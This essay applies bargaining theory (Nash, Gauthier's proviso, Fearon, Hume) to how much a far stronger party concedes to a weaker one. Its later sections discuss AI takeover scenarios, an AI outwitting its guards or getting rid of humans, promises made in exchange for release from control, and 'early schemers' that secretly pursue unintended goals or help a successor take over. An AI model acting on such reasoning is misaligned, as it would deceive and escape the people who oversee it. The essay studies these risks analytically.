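Strong may also want threats to count for less, because making weapons uses up resources. Nash's threat game leaves this out. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied two parties who claim the same land and have to arm before they bargain over it. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns improve a party's chance of winning a fight, and so its disagreement payoff, but leave it less to consume. Once armed, the parties divide the land by a rule they both know in advance.

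They compared three rules. The first gives both parties equal gains over the disagreement point. The second, equal sacrifice, starts from the most each party could get and makes both give up the same amount, so threats affect it only indirectly, by changing those maximums. The third, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, lies between the two. Identical parties get half the land each under any of the rules, so their guns only reduce output. The parties arm most under the equal-gains rule and least under equal sacrifice, which leaves both of them better off.

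A simpler calculation shows why this might not persuade Strong. Suppose two parties have 100 between them and spend g₁ and g₂ on arms. Let w be the weight that their rule gives to threats, from 0 to 1, and let the first party get

(100 − g₁ − g₂)/2 + 20w × (g₁ − g₂)/(g₁ + g₂)

The second party gets the rest of what remains after arming. Another unit of arms reduces the buyer's payoff by half a unit, because the two parties share the loss. If both spend the same amount g, that unit also gains the buyer 10w/g. The gain equals the loss at g = 20w, so both stop arming there. The table compares this with a case in which each unit of the first party's arms counts as nine.

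| | Threats count fully (w = 1) | Threats count half (w = ½) | Threats don't count (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally effective arms | 30 and 30 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| First party's arms nine times as effective | 58.8 and 26.8 | 54.4 and 38.4 | 50 and 50 |

Equal parties would both prefer a rule that gives threats no weight. In the bottom row, the stronger party prefers the rule that gives threats full weight, even though it wastes the most. In this model, its preference switches once its arms are about 4.2 times as effective as the other side's. Anbarci and colleagues found something similar in their own model with unequal parties, where large enough differences meant there might be no rule best for both.

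The weaker side may end up worse off than if there had been no bargain. Treutlein studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but may cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. In one of his examples, two parties get 3 each if both do the best they can for themselves. Bargaining from there by Nash's rule would give them 4 each. One party can also take an action that lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If that outcome is the threat point, Nash's rule gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have got if the two had never tried to cooperate.

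Treutlein thinks threats should matter less among agents who can't communicate than in ordinary bargaining. But he proves that agreements of this kind can be in equilibrium for such agents, meaning that each agent's action is its best option given what that action indicates about the others.

### What counts as a threat?

A bargainer who refuses to reward threats must be able to tell them from an ordinary refusal to trade. Oesterheld and colleagues take a threat to be an announcement that one will do something harmful that one would otherwise have no interest in doing. By this test, destroying Weak's goods is a threat, because Strong would rather raid, but raiding is not, because Strong would do it anyway. If Weak refuses to reward threats in this sense, it gets 36, not 45.

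To reach 45, Weak also has to object to the raids, which means comparing them with a situation in which Strong leaves Weak alone. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one treats as the default. Weak therefore needs something like the proviso to know what to refuse.

The same test also rules out much ordinary bargaining. Workers who strike lose their wages, and they would not strike if it had no effect on their employer. Weak's refusal of 36 hurts both parties, and Weak would refuse only to influence Strong. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post calls his way of punishing unfair offers "pure blackmail". Yudkowsky could reply that Weak only withholds its cooperation, while Strong attacks. This distinction is reasonable, but it again assumes that Weak is entitled to withhold its cooperation and that Strong has no claim to what it could take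 by force.

A party can suffer a large loss even though nobody has threatened it. In another of Treutlein's examples, A and B get 5 each by pursuing their separate aims, and C gets 15, mostly as a by-product. If A and B cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and C falls to 5. No agreement can give A and B 8 each while leaving C with 15. A and B would carry out their plan even if C did not exist, though C might call it a threat. If C can insist on the 15 it gets when nobody cooperates, A and B do better to cooperate without C.

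### When both sides commit first

If Strong can commit to a threat and Weak can commit to refusing, each wants to commit first. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes such a race between Adam and Becky, who have $100 to divide. Becky promises to pay a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99. Adam then has to offer her $99.99 to get a cent for himself, unless he has already committed to never making such an offer.

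Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely binding, so the first firm offer wins. If the parties bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. They are then bound to incompatible demands, and there is no sale. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because it won't receive the other side's offer in time to be deterred from committing itself.

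The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* applies this worry to advanced AI systems. Even systems that are capable in other ways may not be skilled at bargaining, so they might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations. The consequences could include wars between great powers.

Yudkowsky's rule can limit the damage when both sides mean to be fair. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed that each side should get what the other considers its fair share. If Weak thinks a fair division is 55 for Strong and 45 for Weak, and Strong thinks it is 64 for Strong and 36 for Weak, Strong gets 55 and Weak gets 36. They waste 9 units instead of the whole surplus of 68. But each side's idea of fairness affects only what the other gets, so Strong could threaten to lower Weak's 36 to 20 without losing anything itself.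 Yudkowsky prefers to make the other side lose a little more with every step away from the fair division, so that nobody can make such a threat without losing something too.

Neither version helps against someone who has already committed regardless of what the other side does. A comment on *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* points out that the threatener and the target face much the same decision. Each can base its strategy on what the other will do or ignore the other, and it is not obvious why only the target should do the ignoring. The same discussion considers a rock with "$9" painted on it, which represents a fixed demand for $9 out of $10. A responder who refuses at random, just often enough to keep the rock's average below $5, ensures that nobody gains by imitating it. But she can't deter the rock itself, and she averages less than 56 cents against it, when she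 could have had a dollar by accepting.

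## How little can a far stronger party concede?

In the examples so far, Strong could produce twice as much alone as Weak could, and Weak usually got between a quarter and a half of the joint product. Suppose the gap is much wider. Strong and Weak can still produce 100 together and transfer utility one for one, but Strong can now take nearly all of it by force. Weak's share then depends on how the bargain accounts for that force.

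| If they do not agree | Strong and Weak without agreement | Strong's share | Weak's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong takes what it can, and they split the surplus over that | 95 and 0 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Strong can take what it wants only by ending the talks for good | 95 and 0 | 95 | 5 |
| They fight, Strong has a 98% chance of winning everything, and each loses 1 | 97 and 1 on average | 97 to 99 | 1 to 3 |
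| Strong leaves Weak alone, as the proviso requires | 90 and 1 | 94.5 | 5.5 |

In the top row, Strong takes 95 by force and the other 5 is wasted in the struggle. An agreement saves the 5, which they split equally, so Weak gets 2.5. This is Buchanan's starting point, with a larger gap in strength between the parties. In effect, Weak gets a share for making the harvest easier for Strong to take. If Strong learned to take 99 by force, Weak's share would fall to 0.5, even if Weak did all the work.

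### Force as an outside option

In the second row Strong is just as powerful, but Weak gets twice as much because Strong has to break off the talks to use its force. This makes force an outside option and not part of the impasse point.

Suppose that neither side gets anything while they talk and that both are equally impatient. If Strong could not use force, they would split the 100 equally. But Strong will not accept 50 when it can take 95 by force, so Weak has to offer 95. Strong might demand 97.5 and threaten to use force if Weak refuses. But once Weak has offered 95, Strong gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so Weak can ignore it. Strong could also hold out for better terms, but Weak will offer 95 again on its next turn to propose. At most, Strong can gain a small advantage by proposing first. With a discount factor of 0.99, Weak would accept 4.95 now instead of waiting a round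 for 5.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared this reasoning with the usual practice of using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. They called the usual practice "split the difference" and their own rule "deal me out". Under "deal me out", an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. The next table applies both rules to different levels of force, assuming Weak gets nothing if Strong leaves.

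| What Strong can take by leaving | Weak's share if they split the difference | Weak's share under "deal me out" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 5 |

Force worth less than 50 changes nothing under their rule. Above 50, Weak gets exactly twice what it would get by splitting the difference.

The rule would have helped Gauthier in the original example, where Strong could get 30 by raiding. If the parties live on 20 and 10 while they talk, and Strong can raid only by ending the talks, they agree on 55 and 45. Gauthier wanted this split, and it doesn't require Strong to accept the proviso. The 30 doesn't affect the split because Strong does better with 55. But a much stronger party's option to leave can affect the split. If the parties live on 90 and 1 during the talks, an equal split of the surplus would give Strong 94.5. Strong would leave to take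 95, so Weak has to offer half a unit more.

Weak also keeps its 5 unless it is far more impatient than Strong. If delay hurts Weak three times as much as Strong, and neither gets anything during the talks, Strong's share without force would be 75. That is less than 95, so Weak still has to offer 95. Weak's share falls below 5 only if delay hurts it more than nineteen times as much as it hurts Strong.

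When Binmore and colleagues tested the two rules on people, "deal me out" predicted the agreements better. Other experiments have given the theory less support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options along with the cost of delay, the risk of a breakdown and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, although behaviour tended to change in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. The players often wasted part of what they could have shared.

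People also make less use of a strong position than theorists expect. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one side's payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that side worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded to their positions less than the theory predicts. This is good news for Weak if Strong shares the common human attachment to even splits, but we can infer little from it about a Strong that doesn't.

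Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, approach the same question with axioms instead of a model of haggling. They subtract what each party gets while there is no agreement, but treat what it could get on its own only as a minimum. They leave open whether the two amounts are equal. If they are, each party gets that amount plus half of what remains. Whether Weak gets 2.5 or 5 therefore depends partly on the facts. It gets 2.5 if an army already occupies its land and collects 95 during the talks, and 5 if the army is still waiting at the border.

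### When the stronger side might lose

Force rarely has a certain result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that both could have had the same outcome without paying for a war. He treated war as a costly lottery. Let p be Strong's chance of winning all 100, and let c₁ and c₂ be what fighting costs Strong and Weak. Strong expects 100p − c₁ from a war, and Weak expects 100(1 − p) − c₂. Both therefore prefer peace if Strong's share lies between

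100p − c₁ and 100p + c₂

This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. If the stronger party has a 98% chance of victory and each side's costs are 1, the stronger party's share runs from 97 to 99, which leaves Weak between 1 and 3. In Fearon's own example, two equally strong parties divide $100, and each would pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so they both prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

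His argument assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that they can divide what they are fighting over. He considered these assumptions fairly undemanding. A throne is hard to divide, for example, but the claimants can usually compensate each other with money or land.

The upper end of Weak's range depends on what fighting costs Strong. If Weak could raise that cost from 1 to 10, its range would run from 1 to 12. Doubling its chance of victory to 4% would move the range to between 3 and 5. Weak therefore raises the upper end more by becoming costly to conquer than by becoming slightly more likely to win.

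When the range is this narrow, a small mistake can prevent agreement. Suppose Weak wrongly believes it has a 5% chance of winning. It then expects 4 from fighting, while Strong won't accept less than 97, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon points out that rational parties could correct such mistakes by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Strong may therefore not believe Weak even if Weak tells the truth about its secret defences.

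Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose the settlement requires Weak to give up a fort, after which Strong would be certain to win any war. Strong could then reopen the talks and hold Weak to 1 at most. Weak already expects 1 from fighting now, so it has no reason to hand over the fort. Binmore describes a way to trade without trust, in which two criminals exchange heroin for money a little at a time, so that neither gains by stopping to renegotiate. This works for goods that can change hands in small amounts, but part of a fort may be useless to both sides.

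Fearon's range does not determine which agreement within it the parties will choose. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, addresses this by adding a costly fight to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. He calls a party dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it would get from bargaining if fighting were impossible. Because fighting is costly, at most one party can be dissatisfied when offers follow each other quickly. If both parties know the costs, the satisfied party offers the dissatisfied one exactly what that party expects from fighting and keeps the rest.

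| Split they would reach if neither could fight | Who is dissatisfied | Split they reach when both can fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Strong | 97 and 3 |
| 98 and 2 | Nobody | 98 and 2 |
| 99.5 and 0.5 | Weak | 99 and 1 |

Weak does best in the top row, where it has the most to lose from Strong's power. There, Strong wants to change the terms, and Weak concedes only enough to prevent a war. In the bottom row, Strong already has nearly everything, so Weak is the one that might fight, and Strong concedes half a unit to prevent that.

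Weak is in more danger if it does not know how costly a war would be for Strong. In the top row, suppose Weak knows only that Strong's cost is somewhere between 0 and 2, with every amount equally likely. Strong will always accept 98, which leaves Weak with 2. If Weak offers 97.5, it keeps 2.5 when Strong accepts, but there is a one-in-four chance that Strong's cost is below 0.5, in which case Strong fights and Weak expects only 1. Weak's average is 2.125, slightly better than the safe offer, and no other offer does better. It is therefore rational for Weak to accept a one-in-four risk of a war that it will almost certainly lose.

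The risk would be smaller if Strong already had most of what it could win. If peaceful bargaining would give Strong 97.9, Weak could not hope to keep more than 2.1, and the chance of war would fall to 5%. Powell proves a general version of this result for parties who are indifferent to risk. It conflicts with two schools of thought in international relations: one expects the fewest wars when states are equally strong, the other when one is far stronger. In his model, war is least likely when the existing division matches the expected outcome of a war, so the risk is greater when a weak party has more than it could defend.

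### What the proviso adds

Weak's share is largest in the bottom row of the first table, but only by a small margin. Under the proviso, Strong starts with the 90 it could make alone, and Weak starts with the 1 it could make alone. Cooperation adds 9, which they split equally, so Weak ends up with 5.5, of which 4.5 is for its help.

The proviso bans predation but does not make Weak's help more valuable, so it protects only the 1 that Weak could make alone. The rest of Weak's share depends on how much more Strong can make with Weak than without it. If Strong could make 50 alone, Weak would get 25.5. If Strong could make 98 alone, Weak would get only 1.5, even though Weak would be just as productive on its own in both cases.

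If Weak gets 5.5, Strong ends up with 94.5, but Strong could take 95 by force. A purely self-interested Strong would refuse any agreement that gave it less than 95, so Weak can't get more than 5 from such a party, however it bargains. Strong would have to give up the last half unit out of respect for the proviso.

The sum at stake is small here, but it would be larger if force were more efficient. If Strong could take 99.9, it would have a self-interested reason to leave Weak at most 0.1, while the proviso would still give Weak 5.5. As force becomes more efficient, the proviso matters more to Weak, and Strong has less reason to respect it.

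### Creatures too weak to resist

As force becomes easier to use and more certain to succeed, Weak's share falls to nothing in each of the first three rows of the table. Hume considered this limit in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted, and our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

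The conclusion follows from his account of what justice is for. He thought people have rules of property because goods are somewhat scarce, people are somewhat selfish, and everyone gains from keeping the rules. If goods were unlimited, nobody would need the rules. The rules would lapse in a shipwreck or a famine, because keeping them would no longer help anyone survive. We would lose nothing by breaking the rules with creatures who cannot resist.

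Hume's creatures may grow food or build houses that their masters depend on. They still get nothing from a bargain, because their masters can take everything they produce without bargaining. A party can therefore have no bargaining power because it has nothing to offer or because it cannot withhold what it has.

Hume then applied the idea to actual cases. He thought it plainly described our relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the people he called "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same relation to them. The wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken. If they were, what they did was unjust by Hume's test, but the injustice depended on how well the victims could resist, and people who had really been helpless would have had no claim to justice.

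His last case is the treatment of women, who in many nations were little better than slaves and could own no property. He thought that men, if they stayed united, were everywhere strong enough to maintain this, but that women were usually able to "break the confederacy" through their charm. Another explanation is that the men had separate interests as fathers, husbands and sons, and few of them gained from treating every woman as an enemy. Comparing the total strength of two groups can therefore make the weaker one seem more helpless than it is.

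### Big and Little

One critic of Gauthier imagines two men, Big and Little, who can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. If each helps the other, they get two days each instead of one. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive, and he does so because he cares only about himself.

The proviso forbids this, because Big would gain by making Little worse off than Little would be alone. But Gauthier thought the proviso binds people only insofar as they expect to gain by cooperating, and Big expects to gain more by burning. Big and Little might have agreed to rule out such fires if neither had known which of them he would be. But Gauthier's bargainers do know, so Big has no reason to honour such an agreement.

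Little might do better than the example suggests if he can offer unequal terms. Suppose burning him were worth only 2.5 days to Big. Little could always give Big two days and ask for help only half of the time. When Big does not help, he makes a day for himself and has three in all, so he averages 2.5. Little averages 1 and stays alive. This is the outside-option rule again, with burning Little as the outside option. If burning him were worth three days, Little would have nothing more to offer, because Big would get just as much from it as from taking all his help and giving nothing back. If it were worth more, no offer could save Little.

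Now suppose Little can't help Big at all. If Big would gain even slightly by burning him, no bargain can prevent it. Little's ability to suffer makes no difference, because Big's only reasons to restrain himself came from what Little could do for him.

Gauthier discussed a similar boundary in *A Society of Individuals*, using an example of farmers and predators. Farmers who can trade have a reason to welcome one another's presence. A predator may welcome the farmers' presence, since it lives off them, but they would rather it were gone. Gauthier's social contract requires each party to welcome the other's presence, so it can cover the farmers but not a farmer and a predator. This condition protects the farmers from having to give the predator something in return for its restraint, but it also means that the contract gives a predator stronger than the farmers no reason to hold back. Big and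 Little could welcome each other when each had two days to give. Once Little has nothing to give, Big is at best indifferent to whether he exists.

### Is it only a theory of cooperation?

The natural defence is that Gauthier was explaining only the part of morality that concerns what people owe one another as partners. He accepted in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. On this defence, burning Little is still wrong, but for a reason unrelated to bargaining. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly thinks his own contract theory covers only part of morality, which doesn't include our reasons not to torture a deer for fun.

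Hume could easily defend himself in this way because he had a second source of restraint. His helpless creatures have no rights, but people who feel compassion will still treat them gently. Even slight compassion can be enough when the harm is very great. Suppose that burning is as bad for Little as losing a thousand happy days, and that Little can offer nothing. Big can make one day for himself or gain two by burning Little. He would let Little live if he cared about Little's days even 1% as much as his own. But he would need to care at least half as much to give up a day of his own to create two for Little. Slight compassion can thus prevent cruelty without giving the weaker party much of a share, which is roughly what Hume expected for his creatures.

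However, people who are denied justice may be denied compassion too. In Hume's account, the Europeans who thought themselves so superior threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". If people come to treat others gently partly by dealing with them as equals, those excluded from the contract may lose the protection of both justice and compassion.

A theory can reasonably cover only part of morality. But Gauthier gives up more than Hume or Scanlon by defending his theory this way, because he wanted to show that even someone who cares about nobody else has reason to be moral. He can add that most people do care about others, and he expected partners who cooperate successfully to grow fond of one another. But this gives Big no reason to spare Little if Big feels no compassion and has never needed a partner.

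The two parts of morality are also hard to keep separate, because the stronger party can often change who counts as a partner. In the second row of the first table, Strong gives up 5 to secure Weak's agreement. If Strong could spend 3 on equipment that let it take all 100 by force, it would end up with 97 instead of 95, and Weak would get nothing. Gauthier's proviso would forbid Strong from using the equipment against a partner. But the proviso does not apply to Strong if it no longer expects to gain from a partnership with Weak, and Strong can bring that about by its own choice.

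## What share would a far stronger AI concede to humans?

An AI that did not care about people for their own sake would be in Strong's position, possibly with a much larger advantage. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example among AI risk researchers, it would leave humans something only if doing so got it more paperclips. Nash's and Gauthier's rules apply to it as to any other bargainer, and the share they give humans falls as the AI needs them less.

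### What sets the human share

Humans' share depends on what they can offer the AI, what they can withhold or damage, and what it could take without their agreement. It also depends on when they bargain, because these factors change as AI improves. An early AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair its machines, and it would stop working soon after they did. Once robots can do all of this, people have much less to offer, and a strike would do the AI almost no harm.

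The table uses invented numbers. At each stage, the AI and humans could produce 100 together. While they negotiate, each side lives on what it can produce alone, and the AI can use force only if it ends the negotiations.

| | AI alone | Humans alone | What the AI could take by force | Humans' share if the AI respects the proviso | Humans' share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs human workers | 0 | 40 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
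| AI can replace most of them | 60 | 10 | 80 | 25 | 20 |
| AI can replace all of them | 98.9 | 0.1 | 99.99 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

In the top row, humans start with 40 and get half of the surplus of 60. The AI gets 30 from the deal and could take only 5 by force, so force makes no difference. In the bottom row, cooperation adds only 1 to what the two sides could produce separately, and the AI can take nearly everything by force.

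A small share of a large total may still be a lot. If output grew a millionfold from the top row to the bottom row, 0.01% of the final output would be a hundred times what the two sides together produced at the start.

Humans would do much better if they could settle the terms early and hold the AI to them. Suppose they asked for only 20% of all future output. The AI would gain by agreeing while it can produce nothing without them. Once it can replace every worker, it would gain 19.99 of every 100 units by breaking the agreement, and no human court or army could stop it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, with the AI's future strength in place of the fort.

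The power to do damage helps humans less than one might expect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. An AI might give them resources not to, but it might also find it easier to get rid of them. Suppose the AI would lose 0.5 on average to a rival, and could remove the danger by killing or guarding people at a loss of 0.1. Then it will concede at most 0.1 to them. One commenter on Soares's post thinks that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

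Humans may also get a small share because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose the AI values every unit of resources equally, while humans value each tenfold increase in their share about equally, starting from a trillionth of the total. Suppose too that neither side gets anything without an agreement, so nobody has a threat advantage. Nash's rule still gives humans only about 4%, and Gauthier's about 9%, because giving up most of the resources hardly lowers humans' utility. On this scale, 4% of the resources gives them 88% of the utility of owning everything.

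### Trade without protection

People who are optimistic about trade with AI often point out that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, which economists call the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania, which is slower at making both, needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

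The comparative advantage calculation assumes that both countries keep their land and that their workers stay alive. Yudkowsky points out that the law of comparative advantage did not keep horses out of glue factories once people had cars, because it is not always profitable to feed a horse enough to keep it alive. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* develops the same example. In bargaining terms, comparative advantage shows that trade is better for both sides than the non-interaction baseline, but not that the stronger side would rather trade than take the weaker side's resources.

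Suppose a farmer uses the sunlight on her fields to feed herself and does work worth 10 to the AI. If the AI could use the same sunlight to make something it values at 1,000, it would lose 990 by leaving her the fields and trading with her. Trade would protect her only if her work were worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the resources that keep her alive.

Soares similarly argues that once an AI can rearrange the atoms in a person into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment, it has no commercial reason to keep the person. He notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses exist because some people like them. Humans could likewise survive if the AI liked having them around, but this would not be a result of bargaining.

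### No humans, no AI

We have to infer what Gauthier's proviso implies for an AI from his definitions, which compare what each side has with what it could expect if the other were absent. Suppose an AI with its own robots and factories takes all the land and sunlight, and people die because nothing is left for them. The AI would have taken the same land and sunlight if there had been no people. It has therefore made humans worse off without gaining from their presence, and it could have left them something only by having less than it would have had alone. Its position is much like that of the strong man who takes all the fruit on a crowded island, so it might not breach the proviso. The AI would breach the proviso if it forced people to work, because it would then gain something it could not have had in their absence.

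But if there had never been any humans, nobody would have built the AI. On this reading, everything the AI has comes from its interaction with humans, and it may not make itself better off at their expense at all. Humans would be entitled to at least what they would have had if nobody had built it. The AI would also have almost no protection against humans, because it owes them its existence, as the daughter does in Hubin and Lambeth's example.

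The baseline could instead be what the AI would have if humans disappeared when bargaining starts. An early AI would be left with power stations that nobody runs, so its baseline would be close to zero and the proviso would protect humans well. A later AI could carry on without humans, so its baseline would be nearly everything there is, and the proviso would stop protecting humans at about the time they began to need it.

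A defender of Gauthier could say that the AI owes humans compensation for using chips, power stations and scientific knowledge, because human labour produced them. Gauthier defined full compensation as covering only what the makers lose, so the AI would owe people for a power station it took but not for a physics textbook it copied. The proviso would treat the copying like the harmless use of a neighbour's well. If most of what the AI gets from humans is knowledge, it may owe them very little.

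Designers face the same choice of baseline if they build bargaining into an AI's ethics. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected by a decision would reach. In one version, the ideal agreement is Nash's solution, measured from a "non-cooperative baseline", and the system uses less demanding methods, such as simple rules, when working out the ideal would take too many resources. Levine and colleagues count an agreement as mutually beneficial only if it involves no deception, manipulation or coercion.

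An AI that followed this rule would be safer than the paperclip maker, because it would count human gains even when humans could do nothing for it. But if the AI became a party to the bargain, and its baseline reflected what it could take by force, following the rule would still leave people with very little. To prevent this, the ban on coercion would have to apply to the baseline as well as to the negotiation.

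### Promises nobody can check

Gauthier thought that rational agents would restrain themselves because others would then accept them as partners. The critic who imagined Big and Little warns that philosophers who want to derive ordinary morality from self-interest may come to believe that any agent becomes fair and cooperative once it is intelligent enough and can bind its own future conduct. The critic thinks this belief could mislead people about how advanced AIs will behave, since humans might be as weak beside them as Little is beside Big.

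Soares argues against a more technical version of the same hope. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent should cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if the other player's choice depends on its own. The hope is that an AI that reasons this way would give humans part of the universe in return for having been released from their control. Soares replies that it would do so only if it got more of what it wants that way, which requires that people's decision to release it depend on whether it will actually give them that share.

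A short calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the AI promises humans a share s of everything if they let it go. Let h be the chance that they release an AI that will keep the promise, and t the chance that they release one that will break it. An AI that values all resources equally expects h × (1 − s) if it is the kind that pays, and t if it is the kind that doesn't. Paying is better only if

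t / h < 1 − s

An AI that promises humans half the universe gains from being honest only if people are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. Soares doubts that people could tell the difference. They might look at a mind they don't understand, guess that there is an even chance it will keep its promise, and decide that an average of a quarter of the universe is better than they would get from the next AI. But they would make the same guess about a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, so the honest AI gains nothing by being honest.

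Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization has the same weakness, since it works only among people who can usually recognize one another's dispositions. An AI has a reason to show people that it will keep its promise, but a stronger reason to convince them of this when it won't. Soares expects that an AI capable enough to be worth bargaining with would outwit its guards instead. He adds that people who understood an AI well enough to check such a promise could probably build one that helped them without getting anything in return.

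The condition seems much easier to meet when the share is small. If humans ask for a billionth, they only need to be very slightly better than chance at telling honest AIs from dishonest ones. Soares argues that their skill with AIs in general is irrelevant, because each AI cares whether the people who released it could see what it in particular would do. It can investigate this afterwards, when it knows far more than they did. A single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach, which is roughly the chance of eighty coin tosses all coming up heads. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become so confident that people had not seen its real intentions that it would keep even that one system.

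This is a strong objection to relying on a promise from an AI that nobody understands. It is weaker against human promises to pay an AI for help it has already given, because the AI then has to judge people, and people can check at least some of the help.

### One part in a trillion

Yudkowsky argues that we can't expect a far stronger AI to spare the Earth just because doing so would take little of its energy, any more than we can expect Bernard Arnault to give $77 of his $170 billion fortune to everyone who wants it. The two fractions are about the same. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the light the Sun gives off, and an AI that built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth.

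The researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, saw some hope in how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. He guessed that killing them could increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. In his view, keeping the planet livable would set the AI back more by slowing its early growth than by using up sunlight, but he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

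Even the lowest of these figures would be a lot for humans. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The table shows how much each person would get if small fractions of that were divided equally among 8 billion people, who now use about 2.5 kilowatts each.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power per person |
|---|---|
| 2 quadrillionths, enough to run human bodies | 100 watts |
| One trillionth | 48 kilowatts |
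| 450 trillionths, the light that reaches Earth | 22 megawatts |
| One billionth | 48 megawatts |

A trillionth of one star's energy would give each person about nineteen times as much as the average person uses today, and the AI might have billions of stars.

Christiano argues that when something takes so small a share of resources, a very weak preference is enough to decide it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on not killing strangers they hardly care about, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks a trained AI's goals are likely to be messy, so it may well care slightly about the civilization that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

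Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that sparing humans would take only a small share of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a particular cookie, but that this would depend far more on his wanting to than on the size of his fortune. If Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. Soares grants that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans, but suspects that it would then make its own improved version of them, just as people who set out to preserve nature might alter it to suit their tastes or to reduce animal suffering.

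Both sides therefore expect the share to depend mostly on what the AI cares about. The weakness of planning around a slight preference is that it could also go against humans. Christiano mentions that an AI might dislike humans, or might want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

Sparing humans would also mean giving up much more if several AIs were fighting one another. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to an AI with no rivals. But if sparing humans lowered an AI's chance of winning a war against another AI by one percentage point, its expected loss would be a hundredth of what it stood to win, which is ten billion times a trillionth. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. He also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to defeat them.

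He gave some weight to bargaining too. Humans who survived in other possible worlds might reward AIs for sparing people. For example, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that was unsure whether it was in such a simulation might spare humans in case it was. The evidential cooperation that Treutlein studies might give it another small reason to spare them. Soares thinks an AI could work out that it was in the real world, and he sees no reason to expect enough simulators who care about humans in particular. He calls the evidential cooperation idea "mumbojumbo".

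Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs will be content with a modest amount. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies make more money from systems that persist with hard problems, so he expects them to keep training AIs to persist. An easygoing AI might also build a more ambitious one to save itself trouble.

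### Paying an AI while it is still weak

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris set out a plan to bargain with AIs before the balance of power changes. A schemer is an AI that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They call a schemer early if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor. Humans are the stronger party in this bargain, and they want the early schemer's help to stop a later AI from becoming stronger than humans.

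An early schemer has poor alternatives. Its developers will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may have quite different goals. The schemer could secretly try to give its successor its own goals, but people would be watching, and its developers failed at a similar task when they trained it. It could also help the successor take over and hope for a reward, but it cannot agree on terms with a successor that does not exist yet.

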